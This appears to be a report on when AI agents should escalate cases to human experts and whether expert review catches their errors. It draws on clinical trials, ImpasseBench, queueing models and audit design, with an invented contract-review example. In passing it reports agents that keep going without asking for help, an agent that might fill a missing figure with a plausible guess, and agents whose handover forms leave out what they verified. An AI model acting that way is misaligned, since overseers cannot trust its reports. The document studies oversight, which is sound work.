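Looking up a fact is usually better than interrupting someone if the fact applies to the case, but in this study it often may not have applied. The researchers gave the agent extra notes and a checking tool, then measured how closely each configuration it produced resembled a correct one. The score was 0.92 with the full brief and about 0.83 with either shortened brief. Having the supervisor available made almost no difference, even though the supervisor could have provided all the missing values. The researchers regard the drop as mild, but their score doesn't measure whether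 the simulation gives the right result. The study also used only one agent model, with one run per condition.

In the contract workflow, an agent that can't find the liability cap might take the figure from last year's contract with the same supplier. The answer would look normal, and rerunning the task might not expose the guess, since the agent would find last year's contract each time. Requiring the agent to cite the document behind each figure would help, as long as the software also checks that the document belongs to the contract under review.

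Substitutes can't fully explain why agents ask for help too rarely, however. Trinh and colleagues made sure the missing information appeared nowhere in the files, and their agents still left many gaps unresolved.

### Triggers inside and outside the agent

Most of these tests used software tasks and simulated helpers. No lawyer or doctor answered a question in any of them, and in the largest study a request for help ended the run. The tests can show that agents miss chances to ask for help, but not that an agent would consult an expert at the right moment or use the reply well. They still offer some guidance for designing workflows.

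An agent that has a tool for asking for help won't necessarily use it. An earlier version of Ho and colleagues' system offered notes on GEOS through a search tool, but the agent never used it. The notes helped only when the researchers put them in the instructions. The instructions should therefore describe the situations in which the agent should ask, as those in ImpasseBench did, instead of just mentioning that a person is available.

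The agent also needs permission to stop. Chen and colleagues think that agents persist because their training rewards finished tasks, though they didn't test this explanation. A company can create the same pressure if it judges the contract agent by the share of contracts the agent finishes alone, because the people who adjust its instructions then have a reason to discourage questions, including useful ones.

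A trigger outside the agent can start a request for help without relying on the agent to choose to ask. Ho and colleagues compared optional and automatic use of a check for missing files in OpenFOAM, a program that simulates fluids. When the agent could choose whether to run the check, it raised the average score by 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the check ran automatically each time the agent tried to finish, and sent incomplete work back, it raised the score by 0.168. This was a single run of 30 tasks, and missing files are much easier to detect than a doubtful legal judgment.

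The contract company could use the same approach for facts that every review needs. The software would require the agent to give a source for the contract's value, the liability cap and any amendments before finishing. If a source was still missing after a search, the software would send the question to whoever was likely to know. The agent's own requests for help would still be useful for problems outside this list, such as a clause that cites a law the supplier's country has since repealed.

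Ask-F1 and cost can rank the two kinds of trigger differently. Suppose the invented contract agent, which makes 108 errors in 1,000 contracts, picks out 50 contracts for review and is wrong about 40 of them. The outside rule sends the lawyer all 300 contracts on which runs disagree, including 80 that the agent has judged wrongly. Applying the Ask-F1 formula to contracts instead of questions gives the agent 51% and the outside rule 39%. But if the lawyer makes no mistakes, the weekly cost is €29,200 with the agent's choices and €23,200 with the outside rule. Ask-F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, whereas a company whose errors cost ten times as much as its reviews should tolerate many unnecessary reviews.

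Training an agent to ask for help is the most demanding option, and a company that buys its agent usually can't do it. Results so far are promising for models that learn to ask about missing information in software tasks. They don't show that the skill carries over to law or medicine, where it is harder to tell which questions were useful.

Before relying on an agent's requests for help, the company can test them on old contracts. It might remove a necessary fact from 50 contracts and leave another 50 complete. If the agent asks about the missing fact in 30 of the first group and asks a needless question about ten of the second, three-quarters of its requests are useful. But if only 5% of ordinary contracts lack a fact, 1,000 contracts will produce 30 useful requests and 190 needless ones, so only about one request in seven will be useful. At €40 each, answering all 220 would cost €8,800.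 If each missing fact would otherwise have led to a wrong decision, the useful requests would save €12,000, leaving a net saving of €3,200, much less than the test suggested.

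## Whether the expert's review corrects the error

Even when an agent asks for help at the right moment, the expert may not correct its error. The expert may accept the agent's wrong answer, lack the time or documents to notice what is wrong, or find the case as hard as the agent did.

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two errors that result from it: following bad advice and missing problems the machine didn't point out. In the invented contract workflow, a lawyer might approve a contract because the agent recommended signing. Or she might check the liability clause the agent mentioned but overlook an automatic renewal on the next page.

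### What people and AI achieve together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, where 0.5 counts as a medium-sized effect. They did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than whichever of the two did better alone.

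The result depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. Where people did better, the combination beat people alone by 0.46, but where the AI did better, the combination fell 0.54 short of it. In one group of experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time both at classifying birds and at spotting fake hotel reviews. People classifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. On the hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to overrule the AI.

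Few of those experiments used generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same researchers, used AI agents to find and read newer studies, all on generative AI, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also covered AI alone, the combinations fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, people or AI. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so the details could still change.

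The newer analysis is less encouraging about strong experts. People working with AI beat people alone by a wide margin where the AI was stronger, but not where the people were stronger. A company should mostly escalate cases that its expert handles better than the agent, so the expert may gain little from seeing the agent's answer.

These averages don't show that escalation fails. In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after hearing from the AI, and only three experiments divided the work in advance, as escalation does. In the 2026 analysis, experiments with some division of labour had better results, but the researchers only hypothesise that the division was the reason, because those experiments may have differed in other ways. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the combinations, because the researchers identify the better of people and AI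 only after seeing the results.

### When the advice is wrong

Averages mix good advice with bad, so some researchers have planted errors in the advice to see how experts respond. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. They had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult ordinary ChatGPT-4o recommendations, and the other half could consult versions with deliberate errors in three cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants chose to consult the recommendations.

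The physicians with sound advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases. Those with flawed advice scored 73.3%, and their first choice was right in 76.1% of cases. Only half the cases contained an error, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large as the averages suggest. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice lowered accuracy below the level people reached unaided.

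Experienced experts correct more of an AI's errors than inexperienced ones, but can still miss more than half. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the supposed AI rating was correct, but 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

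In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions. After each answer, they saw the answer from CORA, a system that cites medical sources, and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right ones with wrong ones. CORA's accuracy, calculated from the paper's counts, was 87.5%, so the physicians would have scored higher by accepting all its answers, but they would then have caught none of its errors.

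CORA was wrong in 48 of the decisions where the physician had started with the right answer. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the citations supported CORA's, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. These groups are small, and the physicians rated the citations themselves, so those already half persuaded may have judged the citations more generously. Still, a careful reviewer would look for a citation that seems to support the answer.

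Such habits matter more after escalation than before it, as the invented contract workflow shows. The lawyer receives the 300 contracts on which the agent's runs disagreed. The agent is wrong about 80 of them, and she would be wrong about 36 if she decided alone. Suppose both are wrong about the same ten. She sees the agent's answers and behaves like the physicians studied by Chanda and colleagues, who, when shown a different answer, gave up a wrong answer for a right one 64% of the time and a right answer for a wrong one 35% of the time.

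| Before she sees the agent's answer (invented) | Contracts | Her errors if she decides alone | Her errors after seeing the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are right | 194 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the agent is wrong | 70 | 0 | 25 |
| Only the lawyer is wrong | 26 | 26 | 9 |
| Both are wrong | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 300 | 36 | 44 |

Seeing the agent's answers raises her errors from 36 to 44. The same habits would help her on the 700 unanimous contracts, which she doesn't review. If she were wrong about 35 of those and the agent about 28, including five that both got wrong, seeing its answers would reduce her errors to about 24. The rates might not apply to her, because CORA was right more often than the physicians, whereas a lawyer who knows that the agent's runs disagreed has good reason to trust it less.

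Two other trials are more encouraging. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of an AI's responses. When cardiologists used the system and oversaw it, they usually identified the fabrications, and their assessments contained fewer errors overall. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, a classifier could hardly distinguish notes by physicians who had a chatbot's help from notes by those who didn't. That makes wholesale copying unlikely, but it doesn't show that the physicians caught the chatbot's errors.

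### Experts who disagree with each other

Even an expert who ignores the agent completely makes errors, and another expert may make different ones. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe an insurance company that had its underwriters price the same risks separately. The typical difference between two underwriters was 55% of the average of their prices, which is the gap between €10,000 and €17,600. The company's executives had expected about 10%.

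Experts also disagree with their own earlier judgments. Abujudeh and colleagues (2010) had three experienced radiologists reread CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis. They found major discrepancies with a colleague's earlier reading in 26% of cases and with their own in 32%.

A company can run such a test on its own lawyers to find an upper limit on their accuracy, even when nobody knows the right answers. Suppose two lawyers separately judge the same 100 contracts and disagree on 20. If each contract has a right answer, at least one lawyer is wrong on each of those 20, so at least 20 of their 200 decisions are wrong and their average accuracy is at most 90%. It could be lower, because both may be wrong on some contracts where they agree. If they agreed on every contract, the test would set no limit below 100%.

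The lawyers have to judge the same contracts, because otherwise differences in their results could come from the contracts rather than from skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) report how often each of six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm before AI came into use. The rates ranged from 11.6% to 37.3%, but each doctor saw different patients, so we can't tell how much of that spread comes from skill.

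### Whether reviewers lose their skill

Working with the agent might also make an expert less accurate. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced AI software that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared only colonoscopies done without AI, before and after the software was introduced. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before and 22.4% in the three months after.

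The study wasn't randomised, and the later patients were slightly younger and more often male. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but something else may have changed at the centres during those months.

Pedersen and colleagues found no such loss. They followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. The experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before the period and 27.2% after it. The inexperienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, then fell to 36.3% without it, which was not significantly different from their starting rate. The margin of error for the experienced group allows for a modest loss, and several inexperienced doctors did few procedures in the last phase.

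The Polish doctors alternated between working with and without the software, while the Norwegians first used it and then stopped. The studies also counted different growths, so they don't directly contradict each other. Neither study followed experts who, like the lawyer who sees only escalated contracts, mainly checked an agent's work. A company can't assume that its experts' accuracy, as measured before it introduced an agent, will last.

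### What to show the expert, and when

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance, according to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*. But it doesn't eliminate it: the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study committed to an answer before seeing CORA's, and they still gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers that CORA contradicted.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders with 70 US physicians. One group saw a diagnosis from a customised GPT-4 before giving their own, and the other group answered first. In both groups, the AI then summarised where it and the physician agreed and differed. Physicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they answered first, compared with 75% using only conventional resources. The difference between the two orders could be due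 to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the AI's diagnosis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher.

That result is weaker support for showing the answer first than it seems, because the AI alone scored 87% (90% in the paper's summary), so following it was usually right. Everett and colleagues planted no errors in the AI's answers. An agent whose runs disagree on a contract is much less likely to be right than the AI in this trial.

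The trial also revealed a problem with the AI's analysis, which was supposed to be independent but seems to have followed the physician's. In a sample of 58 cases, it contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had gone first, and 3% of the time when the AI had. If the contract software puts the lawyer's opinion into the agent's prompt and then asks for a second view, agreement between the two means little. The agent should finish its analysis before the lawyer answers, and the software should hide that analysis from her until she has answered.

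An AI's explanations are a less reliable safeguard against its errors than they seem. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, even though visual explanations were provided in an attempt to prevent this. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who received a biased answer often failed to improve, and seeing the model's reasoning didn't help them, though the estimates are very imprecise. In the first of two analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues, explanations made no significant difference, but in the second they were associated with larger gains over people alone.

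*Trusting the Tool* may reconcile some of these findings. Explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A page reference to the clause that sets the liability cap takes a minute to check. Checking an argument that the cap is adequate for this supplier takes the lawyer as long as answering the whole question herself, and a fluent argument may persuade her without informing her. The software should therefore show her the clauses first and withhold the agent's argument until she has decided.

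Another option is to warn the reviewer about particular cases. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians received ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations, half of which contained planted errors. Some physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings by three models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9. But the researchers wrote the errors themselves, so the rating models were not especially likely to share them. Models often share each other's natural mistakes, so the signal would probably stay green for more of those mistakes than it did for the planted ones.

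### Physicians who edit an AI's diagnosis

Reviewers often edit a draft instead of deciding from scratch. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues tested this in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), using guardrailed AMIE (g-AMIE), a Google system in which an AI interviews the patient and a physician decides what to tell them.

1. One agent questions the patient by text about symptoms and history. It forms a list of possible diagnoses and asks further questions to distinguish between them.
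2. A second agent checks each message before the patient sees it and removes any individual diagnosis or treatment advice.
3. A third agent writes a clinical note with the patient's account, any measurements, an assessment and a plan. It also drafts a message to the patient.
4. A physician reads the note beside the full transcript, edits either document, and then approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

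The physician can do the last step at any time, because the patient is no longer waiting in the conversation. Ten physicians helped design the screen.

Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. Each scenario ran three times, once with g-AMIE, once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, and once with an early-career physician. None of the interviewers was allowed to give advice. Experienced physicians reviewed the results and edited the notes without knowing who had done the interview. Other physicians then rated the notes before and after the edits.

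| Result | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right condition first on the list (automated grading) | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer approved the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

The reviewers' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnosis in four of the 60 scenarios and made it worse in 13. The same reviewers improved 12 of the early-career physicians' diagnoses, so they could correct weak work, but they had less to correct in g-AMIE's. On average, the reviewers thought 40% of the sections needed changes that were likely to matter clinically, but the independent raters saw no clear benefit in accuracy or readability.

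Reviewers often shortened g-AMIE's notes, for instance by deleting the reasons for its diagnoses. This may explain some of the harm, since raters may have thought less of a diagnosis without its reasons. Vedadi and colleagues also warn that their setup doesn't match existing practice and probably understates what clinicians can do. Even so, the raters approved of the reviewer's decision in only half of the g-AMIE scenarios, and their most common complaint was that the reviewer hadn't edited the notes appropriately.

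The reviewers could also judge only what the interview had uncovered. g-AMIE's questions covered 64.2% of the warning symptoms that examiners considered important, a higher share than either human group covered. If g-AMIE didn't ask about a symptom, the physician had to notice the omission herself in a note that looked complete.

Review took about 40% less of a physician's time than a full text consultation had in an earlier study, and it keeps a licensed person responsible for the advice. But the physicians reviewed every case, including the many that g-AMIE had right, so the experiment provides little evidence about escalating only the doubtful ones. For a company whose agent drafts better than its juniors, the result is a reason to have experts decide selected cases from scratch instead of editing all of them.

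### The handover note

An expert who decides afresh still needs to know what she is deciding, so a handover note should cover five things. The table illustrates them with an invented contract.

| What the note needs | Invented example |
|---|---|
| The question | Does the later amendment remove the liability cap in clause 12? |
| The evidence | Clause 12 and the amendment, with links to both full documents |
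| What the agent tried | It searched the contract folder and the supplier's emails for a signed copy |
| What remains unverified | It found only an unsigned amendment, and it hasn't checked the price list |
| Why it escalated the case | Its runs disagreed, and the contract exceeds the value limit |

The lawyer learns from the last line that the case is doubtful, but not which way the agent leans. The full documents matter because the agent chose the extracts and may have left out the clause that decides the question.

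Agents tend to leave out the state of their own work. In ImpasseBench, the test of blocked software repairs, agents filled in a form covering the obstacle, the evidence for it, their attempts to get past it, why they needed help, what help they wanted and the condition for resuming work. Chen and colleagues had a language model judge the completed forms. Almost all named the obstacle and the help needed, but 35.7% only partly described the agent's progress and what it had verified. A lawyer who receives such a form may assume the agent has checked the price list. Software can supply some of the missing information from the agent's log, which records the files it opened and the checks it ran.

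### Review in name only

A workflow can meet every formal requirement for expert review without the expert making the decision. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a system at the US health insurer Cigna that compared patients' diagnoses with the tests and procedures the company would pay for. Where the two didn't match, a company doctor had to sign the denial. According to the report, doctors signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, they rejected more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

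Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the system used simple sorting technology, not AI, and helped pay doctors faster for common, low-cost treatments. It also said the reviews took place after treatment, so they didn't deny anyone care. These points are relevant to how much harm the denials did, but they don't explain how a doctor could exercise medical judgment in 1.2 seconds.

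### Testing whether a review is real

Time records can show that an expert didn't review the work. If a lawyer approves a forty-page contract in twenty seconds, she hasn't read it. A long review is much weaker evidence that the expert corrected any errors, since g-AMIE's reviewers spent more than half as long as a consultation takes and seldom improved the diagnosis.

The company can also compare how often the lawyer overrules the agent with how often the agent is wrong. Of the 300 invented contracts that reach her, the agent has misjudged about 80. If she overrules it on nine, she has corrected at most nine of those errors. A higher number wouldn't prove that she had corrected more, because she might have overruled the agent on contracts it judged correctly.

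The company can test whether the lawyer's review corrects the agent's errors by planting known errors in her queue. These are old contracts that the agent misjudged and whose right answer the company now knows, shown with the agent's wrong answer attached. The company should also add old contracts that the agent judged correctly, because otherwise a lawyer who rejected everything would get full marks. Lawyers should know in general that the company does this, and the software must stop any planted decision from taking effect. If the lawyer catches 18 of 20 planted errors, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%. Obvious mistakes make a poor test. So does a queue in which half the answers are wrong, because people may look harder when they keep finding errors.

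To learn whether the agent's answer helps or misleads the lawyer, the company can show it to her on a random half of the contracts and withhold it on the rest. With ordinary escalated contracts, distinguishing an error rate of 44 in 300 from 36 in 300 would take about 2,500 contracts in each half, or roughly four months of escalations, and other lawyers would have to establish the right answers. Planting errors would be faster. In the invented figures, of the 80 contracts the agent gets wrong, the lawyer misjudges 10 when she decides alone and 35 when she sees its answer. About 30 planted errors in each half would be enough to detect that difference. The company also needs to include contracts the agent got right, because withholding its answer on those removes help she would otherwise have.

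## Managing expert time and auditing the rule

Reviewing planted errors leaves lawyers less time for real escalations. In the invented contract workflow, 300 reviews of 20 minutes take 100 hours a week, the full working time of two and a half lawyers. If the company has fewer, the agent has to handle some contracts that the threshold would send to a lawyer.

### Which cases to send first

Suppose the lawyers can review only 200 contracts a week and never make a mistake. An error costs €400 and a review costs €40. When three of the agent's five runs agree, 40% of its decisions are wrong, so a review saves €160 − €40 = €120 on average. When four agree, a review saves €80 − €40 = €40 on average. The lawyers should therefore read all 100 contracts on which three runs agree, then 100 of the 200 on which four agree.

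| What the lawyers review (invented) | Errors left | Weekly cost |
|---|---|---|
| All 300 contracts | 28 | €23,200 |
| 200 contracts, lowest agreement first | 48 | €27,200 |
| 200 contracts, in order of arrival | About 55 | About €29,900 |
| Only the 200 on which four runs agree | 68 | €35,200 |

The 100 missing reviews would prevent an average loss of €80 each. The company would therefore gain by hiring an outside lawyer at any price below €80 per contract, which is twice what it normally pays.

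Reviews also differ in length. If a contract on which three runs agree takes 50 minutes to review, reviewing it prevents an expected loss of €192 per hour of the lawyer's time. Reviewing a contract on which four runs agree, if it takes 20 minutes, prevents €240 per hour. When time is limited, the 20-minute review should go first, although the agent is less likely to be wrong about that contract.

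Social media platforms have a far worse shortage. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite Facebook figures from 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts each. Platforms typically use software to estimate how harmful each post is and send reviewers those that fall between two fixed limits. Lykouris and Weng object that borderline posts don't always benefit most from review, because a kind of post that is harmless on average may include a few very harmful ones that a reviewer could pick out. Likewise, if the agent is right 95% of the time on a type of contract where an error costs €4,000, the expected loss is €200 per contract, more than the €160 on ordinary contracts where only three runs agree.

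### How delay grows near capacity

Having enough lawyers for the average week isn't sufficient, because contracts arrive unevenly and some take longer than others. A standard queueing formula treats the whole team as one server and assumes that arrivals and review times vary at random:

average time from arrival to decision = 1 / (weekly capacity − weekly arrivals)

The table applies it to 300 escalated contracts a week and converts the result into hours of a 40-hour week.

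| Weekly capacity (invented) | Share of capacity in use | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 75% | 24 minutes |
| 350 | 86% | 48 minutes |
| 320 | 94% | 2 hours |
| 305 | 98% | 8 hours |

Cutting capacity from 320 to 305 frees only five hours of lawyers' time a week, but it quadruples the delay. At a capacity of 300 or less, the queue would keep growing.

An extra case also delays the cases behind it. With capacity for 320 contracts a week, going from 300 to 301 adds about 34 hours of waiting in total, only about two of which are the extra contract's own wait. If an hour of waiting costs €1.50, the extra contract causes about €50 of delay, enough to make the contracts on which four runs agree not worth reviewing. But removing those 200 contracts would almost eliminate the queue, and with it the reason for excluding them, so the threshold has to change as the queue grows or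 shrinks.

Lykouris and Weng developed such a rule for content moderation. For each new post, the software estimates the loss if no person reviews it. This is the expected harm of keeping the post or of removing it, whichever is smaller, multiplied by how long people could still view it. The software sends the post to a reviewer only if the weighted loss exceeds the number of similar posts already waiting. The same post may go to a reviewer on a quiet morning but not during a rush. In their model, the average loss compared with an ideal benchmark grows at most with the square root of the longest time a post stays relevant. If software alone or people alone decide everything, this loss can grow in direct proportion to that time. The model assumes that reviewers always see a post's true harm.

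### Matching cases to experts

When several experts share the work, sending each case to whoever is most likely to get it right can waste the best expert's time. Suppose that of the 200 invented contracts on which four runs agree, 100 are about liability and 100 are about technical specifications, and two lawyers have time for 100 each.

| Lawyer (invented) | Right on liability | Right on technical specifications |
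|---|---|---|
| Senior | 98% | 95% |
| Junior | 94% | 80% |

The senior lawyer is better at both kinds of contract. If she takes the liability contracts, where she is most accurate, the two lawyers get 178 of the 200 right. If she takes the technical ones, they get 189 right, because her advantage over the other lawyer is larger there. This prevents 11 more errors a week, worth €4,400, with the same number of reviews.

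Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) automated this kind of assignment for fraud alerts in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*. One model estimates how likely fraud is, and a second estimates how likely each analyst is to judge a given alert correctly. A solver then assigns a whole batch of alerts at once, keeping each analyst within a workload limit that can change from day to day. Earlier methods generally needed every expert's opinion on every training case. This one needs only one opinion per case, which is usually all that a company's records contain, though it also needs the correct answer for each case.

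Alves and colleagues tested the system on synthetic applications for bank accounts with nine simulated analysts, who may be easier to predict than real ones. They compared it with a method that gives each alert to the analyst with the highest estimate, or to the next best if that analyst's quota is full. Their system did significantly better in five of the six scenarios, and the average cost of errors fell by 8.4%. In the other, it did no better than random assignment.

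They also warn that such a system could send the hardest cases to the best expert, whose record would then look worse than her colleagues'. They suggest occasionally giving every expert randomly chosen cases. This makes comparisons fairer and shows whether anyone's accuracy has changed.

### What oversight costs

McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) estimates that human oversight makes up 70% to 75% of the variable costs of running an agent on a customer-service task in banking, and tokens another 20% to 25%. The estimate leaves out fixed costs such as cloud infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent, and McKinsey doesn't explain how it calculated the figures. The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion piece by an employee of the database company MongoDB, repeats the figures without adding evidence.

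The proportion is at least plausible. In the contract workflow, reviews cost €12,000 a week. If each of the agent's 5,000 runs cost €0.80, reviews would make up 75% of variable costs. Shortening the average review from 20 minutes to 15 would then save €3,000 a week, as much as a 75% cut in the price of a run. This supports McKinsey's advice to simplify reviews and reduce the number of exceptions before looking for cheaper models.

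But a large share of the cost doesn't mean a company has too much oversight, because the figure leaves out the errors that oversight prevents. If the contract company stopped all reviews, it would save €12,000 a week and let through another 80 errors costing €32,000.

### Selective labels

Escalating fewer cases saves money but leaves the company knowing less about how often the agent is right. The company learns the right answer to a contract only if a lawyer reads it, and the lawyers mostly read contracts on which the agent does badly. The agent's accuracy on the 300 escalated contracts, 73%, therefore understates its accuracy on all 1,000, which is 89.2%. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in 2017.

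D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls testing software on a lender's past decisions. Repayment records showed whether borrowers defaulted on loans that the software would have refused but loan officers had approved. There were no such records for applications that the software would have approved but officers had refused, because no loan was made. D'Amour explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues for calculating the best and worst results the software could have had. With a single group of loan officers to compare against, the gap between these results is proportional to the share of applications that the officers refused and the software would have approved.

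By the same reasoning, a company that never checks the 700 unanimous contracts can't rule out any number of errors among them. Complaints will reveal only some of the errors, because a bad contract that the agent signs may lead to a dispute, but a good contract that it refuses usually goes unnoticed. Unlike with loans, a lawyer can still read a contract after the agent has decided and judge whether the decision was right.

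### A rule that learns while the queue moves

KL-PBD, the method of Saketos and colleagues, learns from the same reviews that it decides to request. It works in six steps:

1. A model answers a question several times, and the software records how many of the answers agree.
2. The software looks up the completed reviews at that level of agreement and calculates how often the model was right. Cases still in the queue don't count.
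3. It replaces this success rate with the lowest rate that is still plausible given the reviews. If there are none, it uses zero.
4. It calculates what another review would cost at that moment, including the delay to later cases. A longer queue raises this cost and lowers the threshold.
5. If the low estimate is below the threshold and the queue has room, it sends the question to an expert.
6. When the expert finishes, the software adds the result to the record used in step 2.

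The third step uses a measure of how badly a true success rate q would explain an observed rate a:

kl(a, q) = a ln(a/q) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − q))

After n completed reviews, the low estimate is the smallest q for which n × kl(a, q) is no more than ln T + ln ln T, where T is the number of cases the system will handle. In an invented example, the system handles 52,000 contracts over a year, and the agent is right on 96% of the unanimous ones. The low estimate reaches 0.90, the threshold when waiting carries no penalty, after about 520 completed reviews. Until then, the software keeps sending unanimous contracts to the lawyers whenever the queue allows.

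Saketos and colleagues tested KL-PBD with small Qwen models that answered each question 20 times. The expert's answers came from the answer key, and the expert had about a one in three chance of completing a review before the next question arrived. The table shows results for the largest model over 100,000 questions, measured as extra loss compared with a policy that already knew the model's accuracy at every level of agreement. One wrong answer counts as a loss of 1.

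| Rule | Maths word problems (GSM8K) | Harder mathematics (NuminaMath) | Medical questions (MedMCQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL-PBD | 100 | 424 | 100 |
| Same rule with the observed rate instead of the low estimate | 426 | 1,057 | 2,237 |
| Same rule with agreement taken as the probability of being right | 256 | 232 | 2,579 |
| A learning rule that ignores the queue | 224 | 7,647 | 7,611 |

On the medical questions, the model was right only 79% of the time when all 20 answers agreed, so trusting agreement immediately led to high costs. Agreement was a better guide on the harder mathematics, where trusting it immediately led to lower costs than learning did. Ignoring the queue did the most harm when experts were slow. In a shorter test on the medical questions, with an expert who could finish only one review for every five questions, the extra cost was 10,060 for the rule that ignored the queue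 and 66 for KL-PBD. When every review finished before the next question arrived, the extra costs were 158 and 113, respectively.

The second row shows how widely results can vary with selective labels when a few early successes end the reviews at some levels of agreement. For the smallest model on NuminaMath, the simpler rule's extra cost ranged from 11 to 10,658 across 100 runs of the same test.

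The method assumes that the expert is always right, and it can need far more reviews if she isn't. Suppose the lawyer is right 95% of the time and her errors are unrelated to the agent's. She would agree with the agent on only 91.4% of the unanimous contracts, although the agent is right on 96%. The software would count her mistakes as the agent's and need over 11,000 reviews instead of 520 before it left those contracts to the agent. A company using the method would need a second opinion on at least some of the disagreements.

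### Auditing what the agent decides alone

Once KL-PBD leaves a group of cases to the model, it stops collecting labels for that group. This is efficient as long as the model's success rate stays the same, as Saketos and colleagues assume. To notice a change, a company has to keep checking a random sample of the decisions that no expert saw.

If the contract company checks 5% of the 700 unanimous contracts, its lawyers read 35 a week and should find about 1.4 errors. The standard error of the estimated error rate, a measure of how far chance typically moves it, is √(0.04 × 0.96 / 35), or 3.3 percentage points. After ten weeks and 350 contracts, it falls to about one point. A single week's results are therefore weak evidence of the agent's error rate. Even if the agent performed as usual, the lawyers would find no errors in about a quarter of weeks.

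Suppose the agent's accuracy on these contracts drops from 96% to 90%. The company could set an alarm for 11 or more errors in four weeks of audits. The alarm would detect the drop about 84% of the time, and it would go off in about one four-week period in 40 if accuracy had stayed at 96%. Until detected, the drop would cost €16,800 a week. Doubling the audit would halve the time to detection and save about €33,600 per drop, but it would cost another €72,800 a year. If such drops happen about once a year, a 5% audit is enough in ordinary weeks, and the company should do any extra audits in the weeks after a change to the agent.

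The lawyers can review 320 contracts a week and already receive 300 escalations, so auditing another 35 would mean leaving at least 15 escalations with the agent. The agent has already decided the audited contracts, so they can wait behind urgent ones. But the lawyers must eventually read every contract in the sample, because skipping the long ones would bias the result.

An auditing lawyer who is right 95% of the time would wrongly fault about 1.7 correct decisions a week, more than the 1.4 real errors in the sample, so a second lawyer should check each supposed error. The first lawyer should judge the contract before seeing the agent's answer, to limit automation bias.

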